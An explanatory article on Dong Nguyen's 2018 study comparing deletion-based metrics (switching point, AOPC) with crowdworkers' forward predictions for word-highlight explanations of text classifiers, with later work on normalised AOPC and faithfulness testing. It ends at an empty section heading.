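# Dong Nguyen on comparing automatic and human evaluation of model explanations

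## Highlighted words as explanations, and the question Nguyen asked

Dong Nguyen's *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (2018) studies how to tell good explanations of a machine learning model from bad ones. The models are text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and the explanations highlight the words that mattered most for the classifier's output. Researchers often score such highlights automatically, by deleting the words and measuring how much the output changes. Nguyen asked whether those scores agree with how useful the highlights are to people. The scores correlated significantly, though only moderately, with how often crowdworkers could guess the classifier's output from the highlights. In some cases, highlights that scored well on the deletion test still led people to the wrong guess.

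Nguyen works on natural language processing (NLP), the analysis of human language by computer, and on its uses in the social sciences. She has a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon University and a PhD from the University of Twente, according to her Utrecht University profile, *Dr. Dong Nguyen*. When the paper appeared in June 2018, at the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL), she was at the Alan Turing Institute in London and the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics. She has worked at Utrecht University since May 2019. AthNLP's *Speakers*, the speaker list of an NLP school in Athens, lists her as an associate professor and head of Utrecht's NLP & Society Lab.

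### Explaining one prediction

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability. Developers train it on labeled texts so that it can label new ones. For example, it might label a film review as positive or negative, or an e-mail by topic.

Nguyen opens with a review of a Steve Martin film. The reviewer calls Martin one of the funniest men alive and says he can be hilarious, but warns that he is neither in this film. The review is negative, but a neural network classified it as positive. An explanation method picked out "funniest" and "hilarious" as two of the words important for that output. Seeing them in bold makes the mistake understandable, because they praise the actor rather than the film. The same method ranked "disappointment" among the strongest words against the predicted label.

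This is a local explanation, an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. A global explanation covers the model as a whole. Developers can get one by keeping the model simple, which may reduce accuracy, or by extracting a simpler stand-in such as a decision tree, which helps only if the stand-in matches the original. Nguyen turns to local explanations because many models are too complex for either approach to work well. Some local explanations list the training documents that most influenced a prediction, but the most common kind in text classification is word attribution, which scores every word in the input by its importance to the prediction. A reader then sees the ten or twenty highest-scoring words highlighted.

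### How each method scores a word

Nguyen compared three attribution methods and a random baseline. All of them explain the class the classifier predicted, whether or not it was correct, because the correct label is usually unknown in practice.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one text:

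1. Make an altered copy by choosing at random how many of the words to keep, and then which ones. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability f(z) that it gives to the predicted class.
3. Weight each copy z by its closeness to the original text x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance between texts and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
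4. Fit a linear model g, which has one coefficient per word, so as to make the weighted error Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² small. The coefficients are the word scores.

The method doesn't look inside the classifier, so it works with any kind. Its scores depend on which copies the random draw produces, and more copies make them steadier but require more runs of the classifier. Nguyen tried sample sizes from 500 to 5,000, with ridge regularisation, a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully, a problem that more sampling cannot fix.

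Word omission is more direct. Delete the word w from the text x, run the classifier again, and see how much the probability of the predicted class ŷ has dropped:

p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Suppose the network gives the Steve Martin review a 0.80 probability of being positive, and 0.65 after "hilarious" is removed. The word then scores 0.15. If removing a word raises the probability, its score is negative and it counts as evidence against the prediction. The method needs one run for each distinct word plus one for the full text, so a review with 400 different words needs 401 runs. That is fewer than LIME uses at its smallest setting here, though the number grows with the text.

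Omission's weakness is that it tests words one at a time. If "funniest" and "hilarious" were each enough to keep the output positive, deleting either alone would change little, and both would get low scores. Ribeiro and colleagues found this problem with decision trees, where a procedure that removed features one by one did badly because a single change often did not alter the prediction.

Saliency takes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the input, which measures how steeply the output would rise or fall if the number representing a word changed slightly. Some researchers use the gradient's absolute value, but Nguyen kept the sign to separate words for the prediction from words against it. Saliency requires access to the model's internals. It measures the slope at the original text, whereas omission measures the whole drop in output when a word is removed, so the two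 can disagree if the slope changes between the original input and the input without the word.

The random baseline highlights words picked by chance. It shows what a score looks like when the highlights carry no information about the classifier.

These methods are still in use, and researchers have since adapted them to language models that generate text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists deletion, gradients and LIME-style local models among the main families of word attribution, along with methods based on a model's attention weights and on Shapley values (a way from game theory of dividing credit among players).

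### The texts and the two classifiers

Nguyen used one sentiment task and one topic task. The sentiment task uses a standard collection of film reviews, half of them positive. The topic task uses the Christianity and atheism groups from Twenty Newsgroups, a collection of messages to online discussion groups.

| | Film reviews | Christianity / atheism |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 1,072 | 870 |
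| Development texts | 358 | 209 |
| Test texts | 370 | 717 |
| Accuracy, logistic regression | 79.7% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, neural network | 83.2% | 93.9% |

The neural network is small, with a single layer of 512 hidden units. At these accuracies, it misclassified about 62 of the test reviews and 44 of the test messages. Those mistakes are useful in an experiment with people, because a reader who works out the correct label for one of these texts will guess the network's output incorrectly.

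Nguyen includes logistic regression because the correct explanation of its predictions is known. The model multiplies each word's numerical value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the sum determines the probability. Each word's contribution is therefore its weight times its value. Deleting a word removes exactly that contribution from the sum, so omission ranks the words correctly, and Nguyen treats it as the optimal method for this classifier. The other methods can then be compared with it. The neural network has no such known ranking, because its hidden units combine words in non-linear ways and the effect of one word depends on which others are present.

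The newsgroup messages have a known flaw, which is that words in their headers can reveal the group. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a different classifier on the same two groups and got 94% accuracy on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above chance.

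### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

A classifier like that one makes it hard to say what a good explanation would be. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Nguyen refers to faithfulness as local fidelity, a term she takes from Ribeiro and colleagues, which means that an explanation should match how the model behaves on the text and on similar texts.

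Simulatability is how well a person, or another model standing in for a person, can predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, add that the predictions should be about new inputs. One test of simulatability is forward prediction, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and guesses the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed this task in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a year before Nguyen's paper.

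Suppose a classifier labels a churchgoer's message about prayer "atheism" purely because the header contains the word "Posting". Highlighting "Posting" would be faithful even though it looks absurd, while the more sensible-looking highlights "prayer" and "church" would misrepresent what the classifier did. The simulatability of the "Posting" highlight depends on the reader. Someone who has learned about the header quirk will correctly guess "atheism", but a newcomer will probably ignore the highlight, read the message and guess "Christianity". If an atheist wrote the message with the same header, and the highlights were "evidence" and "myth", the newcomer would guess correctly even though the explanation is false, since the classifier still relied on "Posting".

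People can therefore guess correctly from an unfaithful explanation or incorrectly from a faithful one. Researchers disagree about whether forward prediction measures faithfulness or usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss Nguyen's experiment under faithfulness. In their account, the person uses the explanation to stand in for the classifier, and the test is whether the person reproduces its decisions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness rather than faithfulness to a model's internals. The header example favours this second view, at least when readers can see the whole text, because they also use their own understanding of the text to guess.

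When people are asked to rate explanations, however, Jacovi and Goldberg are categorical that the ratings measure plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters most when a serious decision is at stake. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program made the prediction.

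### How researchers judged explanations before 2018

The easiest check is to look at the highlights and see whether they make sense, and Nguyen cites papers that went no further. One group explaining a system that answers questions about images counted the parts of speech among its important words, assuming that nouns should matter. Explanations do well on checks like these when they look plausible. If Ribeiro and colleagues had judged LIME this way, "Posting" would have counted against the method, even though the fault lay with the classifier.

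In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) made the comparison with human intuition systematic by asking people to mark the important regions of 100 images and the important words in newsgroup messages. These markings served as a standard for machine explanations. On the images, LIME's highlights had a precision of 0.39 (the share of the highlighted area that people had also marked) and a recall of 0.58 (the share of the human markings that LIME covered). Mohseni and Ragan attributed the low precision to irrelevant regions in LIME's output, but the image classifier could equally have been using the background. Comparing the highlights with human markings cannot show which is the case.

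Deletion tests do not rely on human intuition. In 2016, Leila Arras and colleagues removed the words highlighted in an explanation and measured how the classifier's accuracy changed. Another automatic check uses a model whose workings are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any one text, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. Such tests are quick and easy to repeat, which suits researchers who want to try many variants of a method, but Nguyen calls them a simplistic proxy for explanation quality.

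User studies were rarer. In one by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowdworkers saw explanations of two classifiers' predictions on the Christianity and atheism messages and had to pick the classifier that would do better in the real world. Most picked correctly, although the other classifier was more accurate on held-out messages. In another, 27 graduate students looked at the outputs of an image classifier that the researchers had trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it before they saw explanations, and three did afterwards.

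In that paper, LIME beat the one-by-one removal procedure both in an automatic test and in experiments with people. But the automatic test ran one set of classifiers on book and DVD reviews, while the comparison with people used different classifiers on newsgroup messages. Because the data differed, the matching rankings are weak evidence that the automatic score tracks what people get from an explanation.

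Doshi-Velez and Kim had described the general problem a year earlier, writing that much of the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They distinguished tests with real users on real tasks, tests with people on simplified tasks, and automatic proxies with no people. They held that proxies are most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model in question, and they left open the problem of which proxies to trust.

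Nguyen knew of no work that had compared automatic and human evaluation of word highlights. Researchers were using deletion scores to choose between explanation methods without knowing whether a better score meant a more useful explanation. To find out, Nguyen applied both kinds of test to the same explanations of the same neural network, text by text.

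## Automatic tests: deleting the highlighted words

Nguyen scored the explanations with two deletion tests. Both delete the words of a text in order of their importance for the predicted class, starting with the most important.

### The switching point and AOPC

The switching point is the share of a text's words that must be deleted before the predicted class changes. A value of 0.10 means the label changed after 10% of the words were deleted. Lower values are better, because a good ranking puts the words the prediction depends on first. Computing the switching point requires only the classifier's predicted label, so it works even when the model's internals and probabilities are hidden. Unlike the earlier test by Arras and colleagues, it doesn't require the correct label.

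AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the predicted class's probability as the top words are deleted. Nguyen took it from Wojciech Samek and colleagues, who work on image classifiers:

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · ⟨ Σ [ f(x) − f(x without words 1 to k) ] ⟩, summing over k = 1 to K

Here f is the probability of the class predicted for the full text x, and the angle brackets denote the average over all texts. Nguyen set K, the number of deletions, to 10. A higher AOPC is better. AOPC requires the classifier's probabilities, but it reflects changes too small to flip the label.

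Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting the top three words one after another lowers this to 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30. With two classes, the label flips when the probability drops below 0.50. This happens at the second deletion, so the switching point is 2/10 = 0.20. The drops from the starting probability are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, which add up to 1.25. With K = 3, AOPC is 1.25/(K + 1) = 1.25/4 = 0.3125.

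### How the methods scored

These are the results for the neural network, with AOPC measured on words that support the prediction:

| | Switching point, films | Switching point, newsgroups | AOPC, films | AOPC, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.684 | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.197 | 0.533 | 0.213 | 0.128 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.066 | 0.259 | 0.243 | 0.139 |
| Word omission | 0.064 | 0.266 | 0.244 | 0.142 |
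| Saliency | 0.064 | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.142 |

All three methods easily beat random highlighting, and the best of them perform similarly. The differences in switching points between omission and saliency on films, and between omission and LIME-5000 on newsgroups, were not statistically significant. Most of the other differences were, though some are too small to matter in practice.

The two scores differ most for LIME with few samples. On film reviews, LIME-500 reached 88% of LIME-5000's AOPC but needed three times as many deletions to change the label. It probably found the strongest few words and ordered the rest badly, which AOPC doesn't reflect because it stops after ten deletions. The switching point, by contrast, can depend on words that a reader wouldn't see highlighted. In a 500-word review, a switching point of 0.064 means deleting 32 words, but a reader would see only ten or twenty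 highlighted.

For logistic regression, where omission gives the correct ranking, LIME approached the optimum as its sample grew. Its switching point on the film data fell from 0.175 with 500 samples to 0.081 with 1,000, 0.055 with 2,000 and 0.047 with 5,000, against an optimum of 0.045. On the newsgroup data it fell from 0.439 to 0.190, against an optimum of 0.160. The scores improved as LIME's approximation did, which is some evidence that they track faithfulness. But omission has an advantage in these tests because it also works by deleting words. This advantage cannot explain all of the results, since saliency deletes nothing and still matched or beat omission on the neural network's switching points.

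AOPC can also score the words that count against a prediction. Deleting those words should raise the prediction's probability, so a good score is negative. For the neural network on film reviews, omission scored −0.074 and LIME-500 scored −0.073. Many of the differences between methods were not significant, so this version of the test does little to distinguish them.

### What else moves the scores

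Nguyen found that the scores also depend on the task, the classifier and the classifier's confidence.

All three methods did better on films than on newsgroups. Nguyen suggests that a few words such as "terrific" can determine the sentiment of a review, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more words. This difference need not reflect the quality of the explanations, since omission is optimal for logistic regression on both tasks, but its AOPC was 0.372 on films and 0.234 on newsgroups.

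The classifier matters in the same way. On films, omission had an AOPC of 0.372 for logistic regression and 0.244 for the neural network, with switching points of 0.045 and 0.064 respectively.

The more confident the neural network on films was, the more words tended to have to be deleted before its prediction switched. The Spearman correlation (which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1) between confidence and this switching point was 0.93 for LIME-500, 0.83 for LIME-5000 and 0.81 for omission and saliency. Higher confidence also went with a lower AOPC, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.90 for the same methods.

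Part of the reason is how classifiers produce probabilities. Logistic regression adds up the word contributions in units called log-odds, then converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. If a word contributes one unit of log-odds, deleting it from a text with a predicted probability of 0.60 lowers that probability to about 0.36, while deleting it from a text at 0.99 lowers it only to about 0.97. The first drop is roughly 15 times the second, even though the word contributed equally to both predictions.

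A poor score on one text can therefore result from a confident classifier rather than a bad explanation. Comparing methods on the same texts avoids this problem, because each method starts from the same probabilities. The problem remains when comparing explanations of different texts, so anyone who correlates deletion scores with people's guesses text by text has to account for the classifier's confidence.

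### Comparing models with normalised AOPC

The dependence on the classifier causes more trouble when researchers use AOPC to argue that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared models this way. They show what goes wrong with two small linear models, each with four inputs that are 1 when present and 0 when deleted:

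f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1.0 when all four inputs are present, and their weights are perfectly faithful attributions. Deleting the inputs of f₁ from the largest weight down lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. This version of AOPC divides by the number of deletions, without the extra 1 in the formula above. For f₂ the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. The two explanations are equally faithful, but the one for f₂ scores higher because f₂ relies mostly on one input.

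Interactions between inputs can widen the gap further. Edin and colleagues built one model from OR conditions, where either of two inputs is enough, and another from AND conditions, where both are needed. Deleting one input of a pair changes nothing in the OR model but removes the pair's whole contribution in the AND model. The OR model's scores can only lie between 0.325 and 0.60, and the AND model's between 0.65 and 0.925, so the worst possible explanation of the AND model scores higher than the best possible explanation of the OR model.

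Their remedy is to place each score between the lowest and highest that any ordering of the words could achieve for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Deleting the inputs in reverse order gives the lowest scores, 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂. Both perfect explanations then get a normalised score of 1.

Finding those limits takes far more computation than plain AOPC, which needs one run of the model per word to cover a whole text. A ten-word text has 3.6 million possible orderings, so Edin and colleagues also offer an approximation that extends only the B most promising orderings at each step. It takes about B × N² runs for N words. With B = 5, a 100-word text needs about 50,000 runs, compared with 100 for plain AOPC. That takes about a minute for BERT, a mid-sized language model, on a data-centre chip. A 512-token text took about ten minutes. Models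 trained on one collection of news articles needed B = 1,000 before the limits settled.

In tests on twelve language models, normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the explanation methods within a model. That supports Nguyen's comparison of LIME, omission and saliency on one network, but weakens any claim that the higher logistic regression scores show better explanations. Edin and colleagues suspect that scores based on label changes also favour models that rely on few words, so the switching point probably does too.

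### Texts with words missing

Another objection is that models learn from complete texts, so a text with its most important words deleted may be unlike anything in the training data. The probability the model assigns to its prediction might then fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue for testing explanations on altered inputs that still resemble the training data.

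The objection is weaker for Nguyen's logistic regression than for modern language models, which are sensitive to word order and context. The logistic regression uses only the words and their frequencies, so broken grammar doesn't affect its predictions. Removing ten words from a long review is also a small change.

Zhao and Aletras (2023) propose a softer form of deletion in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they set some of those numbers to zero at random, more of them for words with higher importance scores. They apply this to two widely used metrics related to AOPC. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only the top words are kept, so lower sufficiency is better.

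To compare the soft and hard versions, they counted how often each scored a real attribution better than random scores for the same text. For comprehensiveness, the soft version did so 52.9% of the time and the hard version 39.4%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. Choosing at random would give 50%, but ties count as failures, which may explain some of the low figures. Soft deletion did better than hard deletion in 16 of 18 comparisons. However, it requires access to the model's word representations, while the switching point does not.

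It is also biased, because the size of the importance scores determines how much text is kept, as Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. In their sufficiency test, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60% of the words, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps 20%. The first can look better simply because the model sees more of the text. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the averages equal.

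Another reply is to train the model on damaged inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the attribution relies on. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune an existing model this way before testing its explanations. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that this evaluates a changed model, when an auditor wants to know about the one in use.

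Basu and Chakraborty varied the test rather than the model. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They checked how often the highlighted words preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. When one Llama model judged whether one sentence follows from another, highlights based on attention weights beat random words 86% of the time under deletion but only 43% under replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's figures were 71% under deletion and 92% under replacement, so deletion can either overstate or understate how well highlights work.

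In the deletion test, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than choosing words at random. Most of these used gradients, which often ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence above the words that carried the meaning. Saliency's good results on Nguyen's small network evidently don't carry over to every language model.

### Current use, and tests of the tests

Despite these objections, deletion tests are still standard. The software library *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) has two faithfulness scores for word attributions, Deletion and Insertion, the second of which adds words back instead of removing them. The *EvalxNLP* toolkit (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) replaced hard comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the soft versions, but kept two other scores that drop or mask the top words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses the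 hard versions, removing or keeping between 10% and 50% of the text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses them along with normalised AOPC, and warns that results are comparable only when the words are removed in the same way.

Toolkits that report several scores make it easy to see where the scores conflict. When Dhaini and colleagues ran eight explanation methods on film reviews, saliency did best on both soft scores and worst on the score that removes the top words entirely.

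Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can happen even without measurement noise. In their example, a model gives a score of 20 when all four of its inputs are present. One explanation highlights inputs 2 and 3, and another highlights 3 and 4. Keeping only the highlighted inputs leaves a score of 7 for the first explanation and 6 for the second, so the first does better on sufficiency. Deleting them leaves 5 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second does better on comprehensiveness. They conclude that faithfulness is only partly specified until someone decides what an explanation claims about the model. A claim that the highlighted words were enough for the prediction needs a different test from a claim that the prediction depended on them.

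Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested the scores on explanations known to be perfect. They produced these explanations for two sets of 52,000 images using decision trees, which can be read directly. The explanations fell short of perfect faithfulness on every score they tried, and even the best score was 30% away from the correct value. The researchers judged current scores too unreliable for real use, although results on images may not transfer to text.

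Zheng and colleagues instead degraded an explanation method with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. Their fine-tuning approach recovered that ranking better than existing scores did on images, time series and text.

The most discouraging results concern explanations that language models write in sentences. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited the facts stored in models so that one model's reason for answering that Rihanna is not a singer would be that she is a researcher, and another's would be that she is a lawyer. Each model's explanation is then unfaithful to the other model. They tested seven scores on four tasks and two models, and none consistently picked the faithful explanation more than half the time. Yes-or-no scores did especially badly because they were often the same for both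 explanations. One such score, which is based on replacing a model's written reasoning with filler, went from 1% correct to 82% on the fact-checking task when it used changes in probability instead. These scores don't test highlighted words, so the result is not direct evidence against AOPC or the switching point.

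## The crowd experiment: guessing what the classifier said

Nguyen tested the highlights on people in August and September 2017 through CrowdFlower, a website that paid people for small tasks. In the task, called forward prediction, each worker saw a film review or newsgroup message with some words highlighted and guessed which label the neural network had given it. Workers also rated their confidence in each guess from one to five.

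The highlights came from the random baseline, LIME-500, LIME-5000, word omission or saliency. They covered 10 or 20 words, so each text appeared in ten versions. Five workers judged each version, at $0.03 per judgement. In total, 445 workers made 8,100 judgements on the film reviews and 406 made 7,200 on the newsgroup messages.

Workers who were used to labelling tasks might have given the label they thought correct rather than the one they expected from the classifier. To prevent this, the instructions included texts the classifier had got wrong, and workers who did badly on an opening quiz could not continue. After that, one item in five was a test question with an obvious answer, such as a simple review with only words like "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted. Workers did very well on these questions, so most probably understood the task.

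### Why the classifier's mistakes matter

Nguyen sampled up to 50 texts for each of four outcomes: true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. The network labelled the true positives and true negatives correctly. For the film reviews, a false positive is a negative review that it labelled positive, and a false negative is a positive review that it labelled negative. For the newsgroup messages, one of the two groups counts as "positive".

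The network made fewer than 50 mistakes of each kind, so the sample includes all of them. The reviews had 31 false positives and 31 false negatives, and the messages had 9 false positives and 35 false negatives. Mistakes therefore make up 38% of the 162 sampled reviews, compared with 17% of the full test set.

The text alone is enough to guess the network's output only when the network is right. Someone who ignored the highlights and labelled every text correctly would score 62% on the sampled reviews and 69% on the messages, but zero on the texts the network got wrong.

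With ten words highlighted in the newsgroup messages, omission beat random highlighting by a wider margin on misclassified messages (74% against 51%) than on correctly classified ones (73% against 66%). On the true positives, random highlighting did slightly better than omission.

On film reviews, omission's advantage was about 35 points in both cases. Workers who saw ten random highlights seem to have made little use of the reviews themselves. They guessed "positive" for 65% of the positive reviews and 54% of the negative ones, a much smaller gap than careful reading would produce. The random highlights may have distracted them, or they may have been unwilling to read long reviews for three cents.

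In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) also made sure half of their texts were misclassified. In one task, they showed people only the three strongest pieces of evidence from a text and asked for its label. Scores ran from −1 for a confident wrong guess to 1 for a confident right one. On Amazon product reviews, LIME scored 0.74 when the classifier was correct and 0.64 when it was wrong. DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network's layers, scored 0.47 and −0.01 respectively when it highlighted phrases. Testing only correct predictions would have made DeepLIFT look fairly helpful.

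### Results by method

Crowd accuracy is the fraction of workers who guessed the network's output correctly. The table shows Nguyen's averages for each method next to the switching points from the deletion test. Lower switching points are better.

| | Crowd accuracy, films | Switching point, films | Crowd accuracy, newsgroups | Switching point, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.522 | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.888 |
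| LIME-500 | 0.798 | 0.197 | 0.740 | 0.533 |
| LIME-5000 | 0.851 | 0.066 | 0.761 | 0.259 |
| Word omission | 0.868 | 0.064 | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Saliency | 0.851 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.223 |

The two tests rank the methods almost identically. The order is the same on the newsgroup data, and on the film data it differs only among the top three methods, whose switching points are nearly equal.

The automatic and human evaluations agree less well on the size of the gaps between methods. On newsgroups, LIME-500 needed twice as many deletions as omission to change the label, but workers did almost equally well with both. Omission led by 5 correct guesses out of 1,440.

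Five methods are also very few for judging agreement, and the random baseline is so much worse than the others that it can produce a high correlation on its own. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this problem in machine translation, where researchers validate automatic scores by correlating them with human ratings of whole systems. One automatic score had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 when two outlying systems were removed. For the newsgroup averages in the table, the correlation is about −0.94 with the random baseline and −0.65 without it, though the second figure comes from only four methods.

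The two sets of averages may not cover the same texts either. The crowd saw a sample with extra classifier mistakes, while the deletion scores appear to be averages over the whole test set. Saliency's AOPC on film reviews, for example, is 0.244 in the main results but 0.263 in a later experiment on the sampled reviews.

Highlighting 20 words instead of 10 lowered accuracy on films by one to three points for LIME-5000, omission and saliency, but raised it on newsgroups by two to four points for the same methods. The newsgroup result fits Nguyen's suggestion that evidence for a topic is spread over more words. Workers' confidence followed the switching points on films, rising from 3.40 with random highlights to 3.70 with saliency, but the pattern was less clear on newsgroups.

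### Replacing highlighted words at random

In a further experiment, Nguyen deliberately made good explanations worse by replacing two, four, six or eight of saliency's top ten words for each sampled film review with random words. She then collected new guesses. The accuracy figures below average her results over the four outcomes.

| Words replaced, out of 10 | AOPC | Crowd accuracy |
|---|---|---|
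| 0 | 0.263 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.756 |
| 6 | 0.085 | 0.738 |
| 8 | 0.041 | 0.646 |

Accuracy fell at every step as AOPC fell. This is the paper's best evidence that the deletion score tracks something people use, because the reviews and the network's confidence stayed the same while the highlights changed.

However, the steps are large compared with the differences between methods. Replacing two words lowered AOPC by about 0.06, whereas LIME-5000, omission and saliency differ by less than 0.002 on films. The experiment shows that AOPC can detect a badly damaged explanation, but not that it can distinguish between good methods.

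### Agreement on single explanations

Nguyen then correlated crowd accuracy with the deletion scores across individual explanations. If the tests agree, the correlation should be negative for the switching point and positive for AOPC. These are her Spearman correlations, with asterisks on those that were statistically significant:

| | Switching point, films | AOPC, films | Switching point, newsgroups | AOPC, newsgroups |
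|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | −0.144* | 0.156* | 0.134* | −0.161* |
| True negatives | −0.195* | 0.153* | −0.203* | −0.027 |
| False positives | −0.076 | 0.290* | −0.076 | 0.172 |
| False negatives | −0.283* | 0.367* | −0.181* | 0.343* |

AOPC matches the crowd results best on the network's mistakes, where workers could not rely on their own reading of the text. On newsgroup true positives, both correlations have the wrong sign, meaning workers tended to guess worse when explanations had better deletion scores. Nguyen suggests that the network had picked up accidental patterns in the messages, which confused workers. An odd-looking highlight could have led them away from an answer they would have reached by reading the message. The newsgroup false positives are weak evidence either way because they come from only nine messages.

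Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, and Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) repeat the description in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, but "weak to moderate" would be more accurate. Only two of the sixteen correlations reach 0.3 in the expected direction, and three have the wrong sign. Akoglu (2018), in *User's guide to correlation coefficients*, compares three scales for naming correlations. A correlation of 0.3 is "weak" on one, "moderate" on another and "fair" on the third, while 0.2 is "weak" or "poor" on all three. Statistical significance doesn't show that a correlation is moderate, because with 500 explanations even a correlation of 0.09 is significant at the usual 5% level.

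Part of the weakness comes from the measurement. With five workers, crowd accuracy can take only six values, and chance affects it heavily. If 80% of all possible workers would guess correctly from an explanation, a group of five would make three or fewer correct guesses about a quarter of the time. This noise lowers the correlations on single explanations but mostly cancels out in averages over hundreds of them.

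Machine translation has the same gap between averages and single items. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human translation. For translation into English, its correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single sentences, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019). A deletion score could therefore be a reasonable guide to which method is better on average but a poor one to whether a particular explanation will help its reader.

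### Separating out the classifier's confidence

The network's confidence also hides some of the agreement between the automatic and human scores, because it moves them in opposite directions even if a good explanation would improve both. Higher confidence worsens the switching point, but workers guess better on texts where the network is confident, perhaps because the evidence in them is clearer. On newsgroups, the correlation between the network's confidence and crowd accuracy was 0.236.

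To separate these effects, Nguyen fitted a linear regression to the 1,620 film explanations:

crowd accuracy = 0.472 − 0.365 × switching point + 0.344 × confidence + outcome

The outcome term is 0 for false negatives, 0.053 for false positives, 0.093 for true negatives and 0.132 for true positives. For a true positive on which the network's confidence is 0.90, the predicted crowd accuracy is about 0.90 if the switching point is 0.05, and about 0.67 if it is 0.68, which is close to the average for random highlights.

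The equation also implies that small improvements matter little. It predicts a gain of about five percentage points when moving from LIME-500's average switching point to LIME-5000's, which matches the actual gain, but only a tenth of a point for the difference between LIME-5000 and saliency.

A similar regression replaces the switching point with AOPC, which has a coefficient of 0.543. The R², the share of the variation in crowd accuracy that the regression explains, is 0.177 with the switching point and 0.133 with AOPC. Both regressions also include confidence and outcome, and both leave more than four fifths of the variation unexplained.

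Nguyen's coefficients and standard errors imply that, with confidence and outcome held constant, crowd accuracy has a correlation of about −0.37 with the switching point and 0.31 with AOPC. These are linear correlations, so they are only roughly comparable with the rank correlations above, but they are closer to "moderate". The deletion scores also significantly predicted crowd accuracy on newsgroups, though the patterns were weaker.

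The regression treats its 1,620 rows as independent, but they come from only 162 reviews, each used ten times. A confusing review will tend to lower accuracy in all ten versions, so the results look more certain than they are. The rows also include the random highlights, so some of the relation reflects the easy distinction between random and informative words. Comparing only the real methods on the same review would better test whether a higher-scoring explanation helps a reader more.

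### Two explanations that misled the crowd

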